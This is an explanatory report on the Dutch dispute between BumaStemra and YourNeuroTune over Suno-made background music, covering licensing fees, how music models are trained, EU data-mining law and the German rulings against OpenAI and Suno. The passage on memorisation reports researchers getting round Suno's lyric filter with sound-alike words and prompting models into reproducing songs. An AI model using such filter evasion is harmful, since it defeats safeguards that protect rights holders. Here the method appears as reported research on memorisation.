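# The dispute between BumaStemra and YourNeuroTune over AI-generated background music

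## What a Dutch business pays to play music, and to whom

On 24 November 2026 BumaStemra, the Dutch collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, told YourNeuroTune, a start-up in Brabant, to stop selling AI-generated background music to businesses by noon the next day or face a court case. BumaStemra objects that YourNeuroTune makes its tracks with Suno, an American song generator trained on existing music without the makers' permission, and tells gyms, cafés and shops that they no longer have to pay BumaStemra for the music they play. BumaStemra had not sued as of 26 November, as Boles reported in *BumaStemra threatens YourNeuroTune over Suno-made AI background music* (2026), although IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company That Told Businesses They No Longer Need to Pay* (2026) had said on 25 November that it was already suing.

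A collecting society is an organisation that licenses music and collects fees on behalf of many rights holders. Without one, a café owner would have to find every songwriter on the playlist and ask for permission. These fees have existed in the Netherlands for more than a century. To understand YourNeuroTune's sales pitch, a reader needs to know what they are, who charges them and how large they get.

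### Two sets of rights in one song

A recorded song carries two sets of rights, held by different people. Copyright covers the composition, meaning the tune and the words, whoever plays them. It belongs first to the composer and the lyricist, who often share the income with a music publisher. Neighbouring rights cover a particular recording of that composition and belong to the performers and the record producer, the company or person that organised and paid for the recording, usually a label.

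When a café plays a cover version, the songwriter and the band that recorded the cover both earn money. The singer who made the original famous earns nothing unless she also wrote the song.

In the Netherlands, separate societies handle the two sets of rights, BumaStemra for compositions and Sena for recordings. *Music and Image Rights*, a page by the Dutch background music supplier Xenox, explains this split to shopkeepers. News coverage of the dispute has blurred it a little. *AI music platform facing legal action from recording artists* (Darroch, 2026) is about a threat from BumaStemra, which acts for writers and publishers, whereas a singer who doesn't write music has to turn to Sena.

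BumaStemra is two organisations under one name. The association Buma handles the right to make a work public, for example by playing it in a bar, in a shop or on the radio. The foundation Stemra handles the right to copy a work, for example onto a CD. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, describes copyright as a right to forbid others from using a work without the author's permission, for which the author may ask for money. A gym owner who turns on a playlist needs permission to make the music public. A firm that loads thousands of songs onto a server and sends them to gyms is also copying them, so it has to deal with both Buma and Stemra.

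A shopkeeper who has bought a record or pays for a stream must pay again to play it in the shop, because the first payment covers only private listening. Dutch copyright law limits the private circle to family, friends and people in a comparable relationship, with nobody paying to attend. Customers fall outside it. Sena's brochure for businesses, *Daar zit muziek in*, explains that a business that plays music lets people hear the work of songwriters, musicians and producers, and that doing so in a room open to the public counts as making the work public. Colleagues also fall outside the private circle, so businesses must pay for music even in workplaces that no customer enters.

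### When a business needs a licence

A business needs a licence if guests, customers or more than two employees can hear the music, according to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Applying for a licence for music use*, a government guide for entrepreneurs. The agency's list includes cafés, hotels, gyms, shops and offices. Boer (2026), in *Do you play music?*, an article for the Dutch Chamber of Commerce, adds some that owners might overlook, such as food trucks, tattoo salons and dental practices. Sena's rates for offices and workshops match the two-employee threshold, starting at three full-time staff in its annual price list, the *2026 Tarievenoverzicht*.

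Businesses apply through MijnLicentie, a website the two societies run together. The joint service centre behind it handles the paperwork and collection for most ordinary licences, according to Sena. A business can get one combined invoice for the two separate licences it buys.

A society's repertoire is all the music it is entitled to license. BumaStemra's includes the work of the over 38,000 Dutch music makers whose rights it manages and, through agreements with sister societies abroad, the work of foreign composers. Sena's repertoire grew in 2021, when the Netherlands changed its law after a ruling by the European Court of Justice. Sena now also has to collect for recordings from countries such as the United States, which it previously did not do for every kind of public use.

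The price depends on the sector, the type of music use and usually the floor area. For some businesses, including ordinary shops, Sena instead counts the staff who can hear the music. Sena negotiates its rates with trade organisations, and both societies adjust their rates for inflation each year by the same method. For a gym of 401 to 800 m², Sena's basic fee after discount rose from €569.50 in its *2025 Tariff overview* to €586.01 in 2026.

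A business gets that discount, a third of the price, by registering its music use on its own initiative and paying the invoice on time. If Sena's field staff find unreported music, the business pays the full rate, plus interest and possibly collection costs.

### Why a consumer Spotify account is not enough

Spotify's payments to BumaStemra cover only consumer listening, so they don't settle what a business owes. Van Doorn's *Charging two different fees to private and professional music streaming users* (2019) put the rate at 10% of turnover, or about €1 of a €10 monthly subscription, at the time of a 2018 court case in Amsterdam. Spotify's terms of use exclude commercial use. Xenox tells its customers that the rights organisations licensed such services only for private streams, and Sena also rules out consumer streaming accounts on business premises.

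The licences from BumaStemra and Sena give the gym the rights holders' permission to play music in public, but they do not change its contract with Spotify. The gym therefore needs both licences and a music source whose terms allow business use.

The Amsterdam case was partly about enforcement. Several suppliers of business music, all members of the trade association ABMD, sold subscriptions to shops, restaurants and gyms for €45 to €90 a month and paid BumaStemra a licence fee on each one. They had noticed businesses using ordinary Spotify accounts instead, and they wanted BumaStemra to act. BumaStemra replied that it could enforce its own licences with businesses, but not Spotify's terms against Spotify's customers. The court held that competitors could not force BumaStemra to enforce its rights. But it agreed with the suppliers that BumaStemra could not charge them and the streaming services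 different fees by labelling one use private and the other professional, because they were competing in one market. The suppliers got no refund because they had agreed to the old rates.

As a fallback, the suppliers argued that if BumaStemra was acting lawfully, the court should declare that their service was not a "communication to the public" and so needed no background music licence. Their customers received the music on special computers over an encrypted connection. The court rejected this argument because the service made music available to a certain number of people, and the encryption made no difference. A company that supplies background music can therefore need its own permission, separate from that of the gym that plays it.

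The ABMD suppliers, however, were paying for music in the repertoire. BumaStemra's model contract for such companies, the *Stemra overeenkomst achtergrondmuziek Digitaal* (2023), is for suppliers that put works from Buma's and Stemra's repertoire into their digital music files. A Dutch court would have to decide whether a file from a song generator contains any such work.

### What a gym pays in 2026

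A gym might have a 500 m² training floor with background music and a separate 100 m² room for group classes. *Fitnesscentra*, BumaStemra's price leaflet for gyms, distinguishes background music from foreground music, which is central to the activity, as in a dance workout. BumaStemra always charges separately for rooms used for group classes.

The training floor falls in the band from 401 to 800 m², where background music costs €711.35 a year, or €474.26 after the discount. The class room falls in the lowest band for foreground music, up to 100 m², which costs €612.79 a year, or €408.55 after the discount. BumaStemra's bill comes to €882.81 before VAT. The class room accounts for nearly half of that, though it takes up only a sixth of the space.

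Sena, by contrast, bases its standard gym fee on all the space where people exercise, including rooms used for classes, so here it charges for 600 m². It adds a surcharge for the room used for classes. On the most natural reading of its price tables, the total is €667.88 (€586.01 plus €81.87). Sena's fees are exempt from VAT.

| Yearly fee, 2026 | Area charged | Full rate | After discount |
|---|---|---|---|
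| BumaStemra, background music | 500 m² | €711.35 | €474.26 |
| BumaStemra, class room | 100 m² | €612.79 | €408.55 |
| Sena, standard gym fee | 600 m² | €878.97 | €586.01 |
| Sena, class surcharge | 100 m² | €122.80 | €81.87 |
| Total | | €2,325.91 | €1,550.69 |

The total is about €129 a month, but it could be somewhat higher. Since 2022 Sena has charged an extra 26.6% for the American and other recordings that the change in the law brought in, and it does not state whether the printed rates include this. If they don't, Sena's part rises to about €846 a year and the total to about €1,728 a year, or €144 a month.

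Layout can change the fee quite a lot. Suppose the training floor were two rooms of 250 m² each. If both rooms played the same music from the same installation, BumaStemra would add up their floor area and the fee would stay at €474.26. If each room had a different playlist, it would charge for each room separately, for a total of €758.82.

A gym with a coffee bar pays more, because both societies charge their hospitality rates for that part of the building. For a bar of 40 m², the 2026 rates in the current edition of BumaStemra's *Hospitality* (2023) come to €448.02, and Sena charges €674.32. The total is €1,122.34, compared with €1,550.69 for the rest of the gym. An independent café of the same size would pay the same as the bar. Boles cites an estimate by the Dutch trade site IO+ that music fees easily reach hundreds or thousands of euros per location, and these examples are consistent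 with it.

If a catalogue really freed this gym from paying either society, the owner would save about €1,550 a year, minus the cost of the subscription.

### What BumaStemra's members stand to lose

BumaStemra took in €302.6 million in 2025, somewhat less than in 2024, according to its overview of the year. Nearly all the money from businesses that play music comes in through Buma, whose own income was €254.7 million. Of this, €27.5 million came from workplaces, €17.1 million from hospitality and €14.8 million from shops, according to Buma's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). Its breakdown by sector does not list gyms separately.

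Those three sectors add up to €59.4 million, just under a fifth of BumaStemra's combined income and 23% of Buma's. Only broadcasting brought in more, at €80.6 million. Boles argues that collecting societies earn a large share of their money from these small venues. That is a fair description of Buma, although it is unclear how much comes from small venues, since the workplaces include large offices too. This income is also unusually steady. Buma's total fell by €4.5 million in 2025, mostly because of problems with foreign invoicing and lower online income, while the three venue sectors together grew by about €2 million.

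Buma counts 145,600 licensed locations in these sectors, which works out at roughly €408 per location per year. If a start-up persuaded a thousand average venues to stop paying, BumaStemra would lose about €408,000, little more than 0.1% of its income. One small company in Brabant is not a threat on that scale, but losing ten thousand venues would mean losing about €4 million, and nothing in the business model stops other sellers from copying it.

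Of every €100 that Buma collected in 2025, €15.60 went on running costs and €4.80 into a fund for members' old-age provision and for music projects, which left €79.60 to distribute. At those rates, about €703 of the example gym's €882.81 would be available for rights holders. Roughly a third of what Buma pays to rights holders goes to sister societies abroad, for their own members.

It is harder to say which songwriters receive a particular gym's fee. In 2025 Buma moved background music to a new computer system that it considers much more precise, and some members' payments unexpectedly rose or fell. Buma decided to return temporarily to the old way of dividing the money in 2026 and to settle the differences.

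### Rights-free music made by people

The idea of fee-free background music predates AI music. Xenox offers "rights-free" music through the Unison platform, and Stingray Business' *Legaal rechtenvrije muziek afspelen in uw zaak* advertises it to shops, hotels and cafés as a legal alternative.

The name is misleading, because the music has rights attached like any other. A composer holds copyright in a tune from the moment she writes it. If she joins a collecting society, she generally leaves it to the society to license her work. If she stays outside, she can make her own deal with a catalogue, which then passes the permission on to the shops that subscribe. BumaStemra then has nothing to license, since the tune was never in its repertoire. But unless the performers and the producer have also agreed to license the recording directly, the shop may owe BumaStemra nothing and still get a bill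 from Sena.

The catalogue still needs permission from the person who wrote the music. Her contract sets her pay, which may be a lump sum or a share of the subscriptions, and no published tariff protects her if she bargains badly. But she can refuse the offer or ask for more.

The saving for a shop is more or less all or nothing, because the societies set their standard rates by floor area or staff and by type of use, and their price tables list no lower rate for a business that plays their repertoire only occasionally. A gym that plays a chart station on Saturdays and a rights-free catalogue the rest of the week still pays the standard rates in the table above.

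YourNeuroTune, which Brouwers (2026) profiled in *'Functional, not for the charts'* a month before the ultimatum, offers gyms and cafés much the same way to avoid licence fees. The difference is who gets paid for the music. A catalogue of human work takes business from BumaStemra's members and gives it to other composers, who wrote their own music. According to Nieuws.nl's *BumaStemra dreigt met rechtszaak tegen AI-muziekbedrijf* (2026), BumaStemra believes that when a company sells Suno's output, BumaStemra's members have to compete with a product built on their own work and get nothing for it.

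## 2024 and 2025: how song generators are trained, and how BumaStemra reserved its rights

BumaStemra's complaint about unfair competition depends on what happens to existing songs when a company builds a song generator. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) compares 105 music systems and lists Suno's architecture and training data as undisclosed. But the developers of many other systems have published their methods, which are similar enough to show where copying takes place.

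### How recordings become a model

A developer first collects recordings, along with text such as genre labels, captions and lyrics. Downloading a song to the developer's servers makes the first copy, which reproduces the whole composition as well as the whole recording.

A digital recording holds tens of thousands of numbers for each second of sound, so most developers run it through a codec, a program that compresses it into a much shorter series of codes. The codec in MusicGen, an open model that Meta released in 2023, takes 32,000 numbers per second, divides them into 50 frames and describes each frame with four codes, each from a table of 2,048. The first code is the closest match to the frame. The codec then subtracts that match, finds the closest match for what is left, and repeats this twice more. Modrzejewski and colleagues compare the result to a sketch followed by finer and finer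 corrections. A second of music becomes 200 codes, and a four-minute song becomes 48,000, or about 66 kilobytes.

A matching decoder can turn these codes back into a recognisable recording. A developer that stores its training set in this form therefore has, in practice, a second copy of every song.

For training, software feeds the model the start of a coded song, and the model assigns a probability to every code that could come next. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the code that actually follows. Spreading the probability evenly over 2,048 codes gives a penalty of 7.6, while giving the right code a 50% chance reduces it to 0.7. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty. Over millions of songs, the model mostly learns patterns that many songs share, such as how drum beats differ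 between country and rock. But memorizing a particular song also lowers the penalty, especially if that song appears many times in the training data.

Other developers train a model to remove noise. They compress a recording into a set of ordinary numbers, h₀, and blend it with random noise, ε:

$$h_t = \alpha_t h_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

Here α and σ set how much music and noise the blend contains at stage t. The model estimates the noise, and the penalty is the squared difference between its estimate and the real noise. Several recent song generators combine the two methods. In Qwen-Music, from the Chinese company Alibaba, a language model first writes a melody, then a denoising model fills in the sound. Its developers trained it on more than five million hours of audio.

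### How a request becomes a track

When a user asks for calm lounge music with soft piano, a text encoder turns the words into numbers that influence every prediction. The numbers have this effect because the model was trained on recordings paired with descriptions. A model like MusicGen then picks codes step by step, partly at random, so the same request gives a different track each time. A 30-second clip takes 1,503 steps, after which the decoder turns the codes into sound. A denoising model instead starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, each of which updates the whole clip.

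The generator does not look up songs in a database when it produces a track. It makes a new copy at this stage only if the track reproduces a recognisable part of an existing song.

### What Suno has admitted

Major record labels sued Suno in a federal court in Massachusetts in June 2024. In its answer that August, Suno (2024) described its training data as "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, combined with text descriptions from similar sources. It put the number of recordings in the tens of millions and accepted that the labels' music was presumably among them. It argued that American law permits making copies that the public never hears and that serve only to analyse patterns in music. It also said that its model was not a library of songs and did not stitch samples together.

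At three minutes each, just ten million recordings would last 500,000 hours. By comparison, Meta trained MusicGen on about 20,000 hours of licensed music.

Suno said in 2024 that it had respected paywalls, passwords "and the like". The labels later alleged that it had ripped music from YouTube. In its answer of 1 September 2026, Suno (2026) admitted that it had obtained training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free program for downloading online video and audio, but denied that this was unlawful. It repeated the admission on 20 October in response to a second suit, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Separately, Suno asked the court to keep the exact number of training files under seal, and the labels opposed this in June 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony urge court to reject Suno's bid*.

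These admissions are not enough to prove an individual songwriter's case. In *AI-muziek* (2026), the Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag put viewers' questions to Etienne Valk, a copyright researcher at the University of Amsterdam. It explains that if a song was already online, Suno probably trained on it, but that this does not establish what role the song played. According to BumaStemra (2026), Valk said at a music industry conference in January 2026 that he hoped lawmakers would reverse the burden of proof, so that AI companies would have to show that they had not used a work unlawfully.

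BumaStemra can show more easily than a single songwriter that its music was used in training. Its repertoire is international, so a company that took nearly all the music it could find online probably took at least some of it.

BumaStemra also represents compositions, which weakens one of Suno's better arguments. The labels had entered the lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode" with a description of its style, and reported that the output matched the rhythm of the chorus and the melodic shape of "go Johnny, go, go". Suno replied that hundreds of recordings of the song exist, so the output could not show that it had copied Universal's. It added that the similarities were largely features of the composition, and that two music publishers held the rights to it. It also relied on an American rule that the rights in a recording cover only the actual recorded sounds, so anyone may imitate them. These are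 good answers to a record label but much less useful against a society for composers and publishers, because a new performance of the same melody still uses the composition. Suno itself pointed out that no other part of copyright law contains this rule on imitation.

### How much a model memorises

Suno says it has safeguards against outputs that come too close to a training recording. For example, its tool refuses requests that name an artist and scans audio that users upload. These safeguards are meant to deal with memorisation, in which a model retains a training work closely enough to reproduce recognisable parts of it. A Munich court has since treated memorisation as infringement.

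*YuE* (2025), a paper by the developers of the open song generator of the same name, reports a test for memorisation. The developers gave the model the original lyrics and a 30-second excerpt of songs from its training set, which makes copying more likely than usual. They then used software for recognising cover versions to compare 1,200 training songs with 1,200 outputs. The top 1% of similarity scores were well below those for known covers of the same song, and moderate even compared with those for songs that only shared a genre. The paper concludes that YuE recombines patterns and does not memorise entire songs. That may be right, but a whole-song comparison can miss a copied chorus in an otherwise new track.

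Other researchers, Roh and colleagues, did get YuE to replicate popular songs by prompting it with their exact lyrics, according to *Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026). Roh's team also got around Suno's lyric filter by replacing words with similar-sounding ones, such as "Bob's confetti" for "mom's spaghetti". They tested fewer than 50 songs, so their work shows that copying can happen but not how common it is. Both results could be true if models retain a few famous songs and very little of most others.

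This would fit what researchers know about the causes of memorisation. Audio models memorise more when their training set is smaller, which favours Suno because its training set is huge. But they also memorise more when the training data contains duplicates, and the hundreds of recordings of "Johnny B. Goode" that Suno cited in its defence are near-duplicates in melody.

Vohra and colleagues investigated whether a model links lyrics to the artist who sang them, which is subtler than copying. They collected the lyrics of 2,000 songs, 20 each from 100 artists, and disguised any mention of the artist's name. They fed the lyrics into ACE-Step 1.5, another open song generator, and recorded the activity in the part that processes lyrics. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the artist from this activity and tested it on songs that were not used to train it.

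It was right 34.4% of the time, against 1% by chance. A classifier that used only the words in the lyrics was right 8.5% of the time, and one that used the general-purpose word representations that the lyric encoder starts with was right 15.3% of the time, so training on songs had evidently added information about artists. Much less of that information carried over into the generated audio, from which a classifier named the right artist 10.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the original recordings.

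The experiment does not prove that ACE-Step's developers used these particular songs, because they have not documented the 1.8 million songs in the training set. Sounding like an artist is not infringement either. Valk told EenVandaag that anyone may make music that sounds like Bach or Taylor Swift, since copyright does not protect style. Copyright can protect a particular piece, a recognisable melody or a lyric.

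Copying can also be very rare. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), researchers audited a system that generates stems, the separate instrument or voice tracks of a song. They reused the exact inputs from training, searched the training set for similar stems and had listeners judge the closest matches. They counted a match against the system only if its log of inputs did not name the copied stem's rights holders. They found one such match, and none with inputs from outside the training set.

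The models in these studies were given lyrics, audio excerpts or the original training inputs. A plain request for lounge music contains far less information about any specific song, so a model is probably less likely to reproduce one, although none of these experiments measured this. If so, BumaStemra has a better chance of successfully challenging the copies Suno made for training than the tracks it generates.

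### The text and data mining exception

European law may allow copying for training without permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which the Netherlands implemented as Article 15o of its Copyright Act, lets anyone copy works to analyse them automatically, including for profit. The two main conditions of this text and data mining exception are that the person making the copy has lawful access to the work and that the rights holder has not reserved the right to such use. Suno's use of YT-DLP could matter for the first condition if a court found that Suno had used the tool to bypass a technical barrier on YouTube.

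It was unclear whether the exception covered AI training. A much-cited German study argued that it did not, partly because lawmakers never had AI training in mind. Hugenholtz (2026), in *De AI-Verordening, de Code of Practice en het auteursrecht*, considers the question settled by the EU's AI Act, which requires AI companies to respect reservations under Article 4. That requirement would be pointless if Article 4 did not apply to training. Courts in Hamburg and Munich have reasoned the same way.

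A developer with lawful access to a work can train on it for free unless the rights holder has made a valid reservation. In that case, the developer again needs permission, and the rights holder can ask for money.

BumaStemra has made such a reservation for its whole repertoire, in a statement on its website that cites Article 15o. Anyone who wants to mine the repertoire to develop AI must first get BumaStemra's authorisation, on terms that include fair payment. BumaStemra also acknowledges in the statement the "vast potential" of AI as a tool for musicians. In January 2026 BumaStemra said that it was working on a licence for training. The price would depend partly on the value of the music the model produces, so BumaStemra planned a trial of technology that links outputs to the training music that influenced them. Ashley Burgoyne of the University of Amsterdam said that the mathematical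 formulas for this already existed but that the task was complex.

The timing of the reservation could become a problem. BumaStemra's statement is undated and applies "henceforth". It describes the rise of ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, as recent, so BumaStemra may have written it in late 2023 or soon after. Suno launched a test version of its generator in July 2023, and the reservation does not obviously cover copies Suno made before BumaStemra issued it. But Suno released three more versions in 2024, and it may well have made any new copies for them after the reservation.

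### What form a reservation must take

The directive requires rights holders to reserve their rights expressly and "in an appropriate manner". For works online, it gives machine-readable means as the example, because AI companies collect material with crawlers, programs that visit millions of web pages without interpreting the legal notices on them. The usual signal is robots.txt, a small file in which a website's owner states which crawlers may visit which pages.

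A newspaper can reserve its rights in its own website's robots.txt file, but a songwriter's music may be on YouTube, a label's site and a dozen other places where someone else writes that file. BumaStemra's reservation is ordinary prose on its own website, and a crawler that found a Dutch song elsewhere would have no reason to look there. A developer could argue that this is not an appropriate manner of reserving rights. BumaStemra could answer that machine-readable means are only an example, and that a company copying nearly all the music on the internet can be expected to check with the main collecting societies. Valk's remarks about the German case against OpenAI lend this some support. He told EenVandaag that the use of song lyrics was clearly not allowed, especially because GEMA, BumaStemra's German counterpart, had reserved its members' rights.

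The Amsterdam District Court decided a related dispute, DPG Media v HowardsHome, on 30 October 2024. Large news publishers had sued HowardsHome, a service that alerts customers to Dutch news. It processed up to 30,000 links a day from RSS feeds, lists of new articles that websites publish for software to read. TechnoLlama's *Can a Dutch case about RSS teach us anything about AI copyright* drew attention to the case because some of the same issues arise when AI companies rely on the text and data mining exception. The ruling is not final, since an appeal had been filed by April 2026, according to a case summary by the law firm CMS. The songwriters also face a problem the publishers did not, because their work appears on other people's websites.

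### What the AI Act adds

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations of rights. Providers of models that were on the European market before that date have until August 2027. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content, which could help rights holders find out whether a company used their work. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

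Hugenholtz, an emeritus professor at the University of Amsterdam, cautions that having a policy is not the same as complying with every detail of copyright law. The duty to have a policy is administrative, so a company that neglects it may face a fine but does not thereby infringe anyone's copyright. German scholars disagree about whether rights holders could enforce the duty themselves in a civil court.

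A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out specific measures for meeting this duty. Companies that sign it promise not to bypass technical protection, to obey robots.txt and to recognise other widely used machine-readable signals. They also promise safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training material, which goes further than the exception requires. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are among the signatories.

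It is uncertain whether any of this binds Suno. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of different tasks, and a model that only makes music may not qualify.

Suno has its headquarters in Massachusetts, and copying for training normally falls under the law of the country where it takes place. A recital in the AI Act, part of its explanatory introduction, suggests that the Act's copyright duty applies wherever a company trains its model, so that nobody gains an advantage by training under laxer rules. Some scholars accept this as a condition for entering the European market. Others, such as João Pedro Quintais, object that a recital cannot create an obligation that the articles do not contain. Hugenholtz describes a compromise in which companies would have to respect European reservations everywhere but would not have to follow the rest of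 EU copyright law abroad. On that reading, BumaStemra's reservation would matter even for training in America, but it would be a question for the European Commission and would not give BumaStemra grounds to claim infringement.

### Who owns a generated track

Neither the AI company nor the person who typed the prompt automatically owns the copyright in an AI-generated track. Valk told EenVandaag that a user can have copyright in the result if they can show that they made enough free and creative choices in the prompt. A close resemblance to an existing song can prevent this. An artist whose work was in the training data has no copyright in the track if no existing song is recognisable in it. The boundary is not always clear, and a court ultimately decides.

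A short request for relaxing piano music seems to fall well below Valk's threshold. The user has chosen a style, which copyright does not protect, and has left the melody and arrangement to the machine. Suno says its website returns two files for each prompt, which shows how much the prompt leaves open. A user who writes the lyrics, or reworks a track over many rounds, has a better case for protection. Lyrics that a person wrote are protected even if the music is not.

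Under its terms of use, Suno assigns to paying subscribers all the rights it owns in the tracks they generate, while users of the free version may not use theirs commercially. But Suno can only assign rights that exist, so a company that sells such tracks may have no copyright with which to stop a competitor from copying them. The company could replace the tracks for 1.2 cents each, because the $24 Premier subscription covers 2,000 tracks a month.

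BumaStemra has to make the same distinction when its own members use AI. It offers them four options for registering a work:

| Option | Type of work | What BumaStemra collects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Partly the member's own, partly AI-generated | Royalties for the member's part only |
| 3 | AI-assisted | Full royalties |
| 4 | AI-generated, without copyright protection | Nothing, and the member cannot register it |

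Under the first two options, BumaStemra gives the work a smaller share of the money it distributes. A gym that plays the song still pays the same standard fee. A member who writes lyrics and has AI compose the music must list the composer as "AI BUMASTEMRA". BumaStemra explains that it uses this name because its system cannot register a work without a composer, and that it collects nothing for the AI's part.

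Members decide for themselves whether the third or fourth option applies, and the difference can be worth a full royalty. BumaStemra assumes that a work contains enough creative choices if the member believes it does. It says it is legally obliged to represent all copyright holders, and that many members already use AI. The arrangement relies heavily on members' honesty, because a member who typed one sentence into Suno has a financial reason to call the result AI-assisted.

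BumaStemra excludes the fourth category because a collecting society represents copyright owners, and a track without copyright has none. The exclusion is awkward for BumaStemra in its dispute with YourNeuroTune. If a background track came from a simple prompt and reproduces no existing song, then under BumaStemra's own rules there is nothing in the track itself to license, and it would have to base its objection on the songs that Suno copied for training.

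## November 2025 to July 2026: German courts rule against OpenAI and Suno

BumaStemra's best precedent for an objection based on training comes from Munich, where its German counterpart GEMA won two cases against AI companies. The same chamber of the Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright in nine German song lyrics, and in July 2026 that Suno had infringed copyright in the music of six hits. Neither ruling is final, and Dutch judges do not have to follow them. Courts in Hamburg and London have answered related questions differently.

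### Nine lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA sued OpenAI in November 2024 over nine song lyrics, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos durch die Nacht", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and a birthday song by Rolf Zuckowski. Users could get the lyrics from ChatGPT by asking for them by song title. According to GEMA, this worked without internet access, so the words had to come from the model.

A language model predicts the next word, much as song generators predict codes, and contains no file of lyrics. It can be expected to reproduce a long text word for word only if the right word is almost certain at nearly every step. If each correct word of a 300-word lyric had a 50% chance, the chance of getting the whole text would be roughly 1 in 10⁹⁰. At 99% per word, it would be about 1 in 20. A model that regularly reproduces a lyric must therefore have retained it in some form. The legal question is whether that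 form counts as a copy.

The court held that storing song lyrics in a model counts as reproducing them. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound and keeps the rest as numbers but is still a copy of the song. Henneberg (2026), in *GEMA vs. the AI Titans (Suno.ai & OpenAI)*, writes that it makes no legal difference whether the words are in a database or a neural network.

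OpenAI could not rely on the text and data mining exception either. The court divided the making of a model into phases. Copying texts to assemble a training set can fall under the exception, because those copies are used to extract information, such as patterns in language. Keeping a whole lyric in the model goes beyond extracting information, so the exception does not cover it. On this reasoning, it hardly matters whether GEMA had validly reserved its members' rights, because a copy outside the exception needs permission anyway.

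The judges also rejected OpenAI's other defences. They did not accept that ChatGPT's use of the songs was quotation, pastiche or private copying, or that OpenAI was a research organisation. They held OpenAI responsible for the output because it had chosen the training data and built the model. Thyagarajan reported in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that a simple prompt does not shift liability to the user.

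According to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025), the court granted most of GEMA's claims, including those for an injunction, disclosure and damages, but dismissed its claim that ChatGPT violated lyricists' personality rights when, as sometimes happened, it attributed garbled versions of their lyrics to them. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, where the case was still pending when the Suno ruling came out.

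### Six songs in a Munich courtroom

GEMA sued Suno on 21 January 2025, four days after its lawyers sent a warning letter. Suno asked the court to remove the presiding judge, Elke Schwager, who had also presided in the OpenAI case. The court refused, but the request delayed the first hearing from 26 January to 9 March 2026. At that hearing, the judges played the six originals and Suno's versions.

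GEMA's staff and lawyers had produced those versions by entering a song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "Latino Pop". They specified nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The lyrics were not in dispute this time, since GEMA had supplied them, so the issue was whether the versions reproduced the original tune.

| Song | Writers of the music at issue | Identical prompts entered |
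|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Kristina Bach | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | Marian Gold, Bernhard Lloyd, Frank Mertens | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | Frank Farian | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | Marian Gold, Bernhard Lloyd, Frank Mertens | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | Frank Farian, Fred Jay, George Reyam | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5", chorus only | David Lubega, Christian Pletschacher | 4 |

Some coverage lists other songs. For example, DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026) includes Modern Talking's "Cheri Cheri Lady". GEMA had named that song when it announced the case, but it is not among the six that the court ruled on.

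Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the similarities. It said the lyrics determine the number of syllables and the stresses, and therefore much of the rhythm and the shape of the melody. GEMA had also made 338 attempts, yielding up to 676 recordings at two per prompt, and had chosen the most striking for each song. GEMA replied that the lyrics influence only the stress on syllables and that many of its other attempts had also produced infringing music.

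GEMA could choose the best of 352 recordings for "Atemlos", which makes a chance resemblance more likely, but probably not likely enough to explain the similarity. If only three pitches were plausible for each of the first twelve notes of a chorus, there would be 531,441 possible melodies, and 352 random attempts would produce a particular one less than 0.1% of the time. The true probability is higher, because real melodies follow conventions and a recognisable resemblance needn't be exact. For "Mambo No. 5", though, GEMA had only eight recordings to choose from, generated with four prompts.

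The judges compared the music themselves. They considered reports from both sides' experts but refused to appoint their own, because they belonged to the public familiar with music. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* describes passages in the ruling on alternating bass figures and on a minor sixth that replaces a major sixth, changes the judges thought too small to hide the original. An appeal court may want an independent musicologist to check that finding, because the rest of the ruling depends on the outputs being recognisable.

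### Copies stored in Germany

Suno trained its models in the United States, but it uses an outside provider to store the model on servers in Germany so that German users get fast responses. If the model contains a song, a copy of that song is in Germany, and German copyright law applies.

Suno denied that the model contains any songs. It argued that the parameters (the model's internal numbers) record general musical patterns, that converting sound into codes destroys detail, and that nobody can play a parameter the way they play an MP3. It also argued that the parameters don't have enough room for even 1% of the training data.

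That rules out a model that stores its whole training set, but GEMA did not need to prove that the model stored all of it. Suno has said its training set contains tens of millions of recordings, and 1% of even ten million would be 100,000 songs. Suno asked why a model that had stored only a small selection would have stored these six. One plausible answer is that they are famous enough to occur many times in the training data, which makes memorisation more likely.

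The court concluded that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model had memorised the songs. It reasoned that the model always calculates the same probabilities for the same input, and that randomness enters only when software picks from them. It therefore considered the song fixed in those probabilities, even if a user needs several tries to get it out. The court did not require an exact match with the original. The judges again compared the model with compressed files, this time both MP3 and JPEG.

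The text and data mining exception did not apply, for two reasons. As in the OpenAI case, the judges held that a permanent copy inside the model does not serve analysis. They also held that Suno never had lawful access to the recordings. YouTube plays a video from a hidden address, which it generates with a frequently changing algorithm known as the rolling cipher. Suno bypassed the cipher to download the songs. The court considered the cipher an effective technical protection measure, so the exception never covered the copies.

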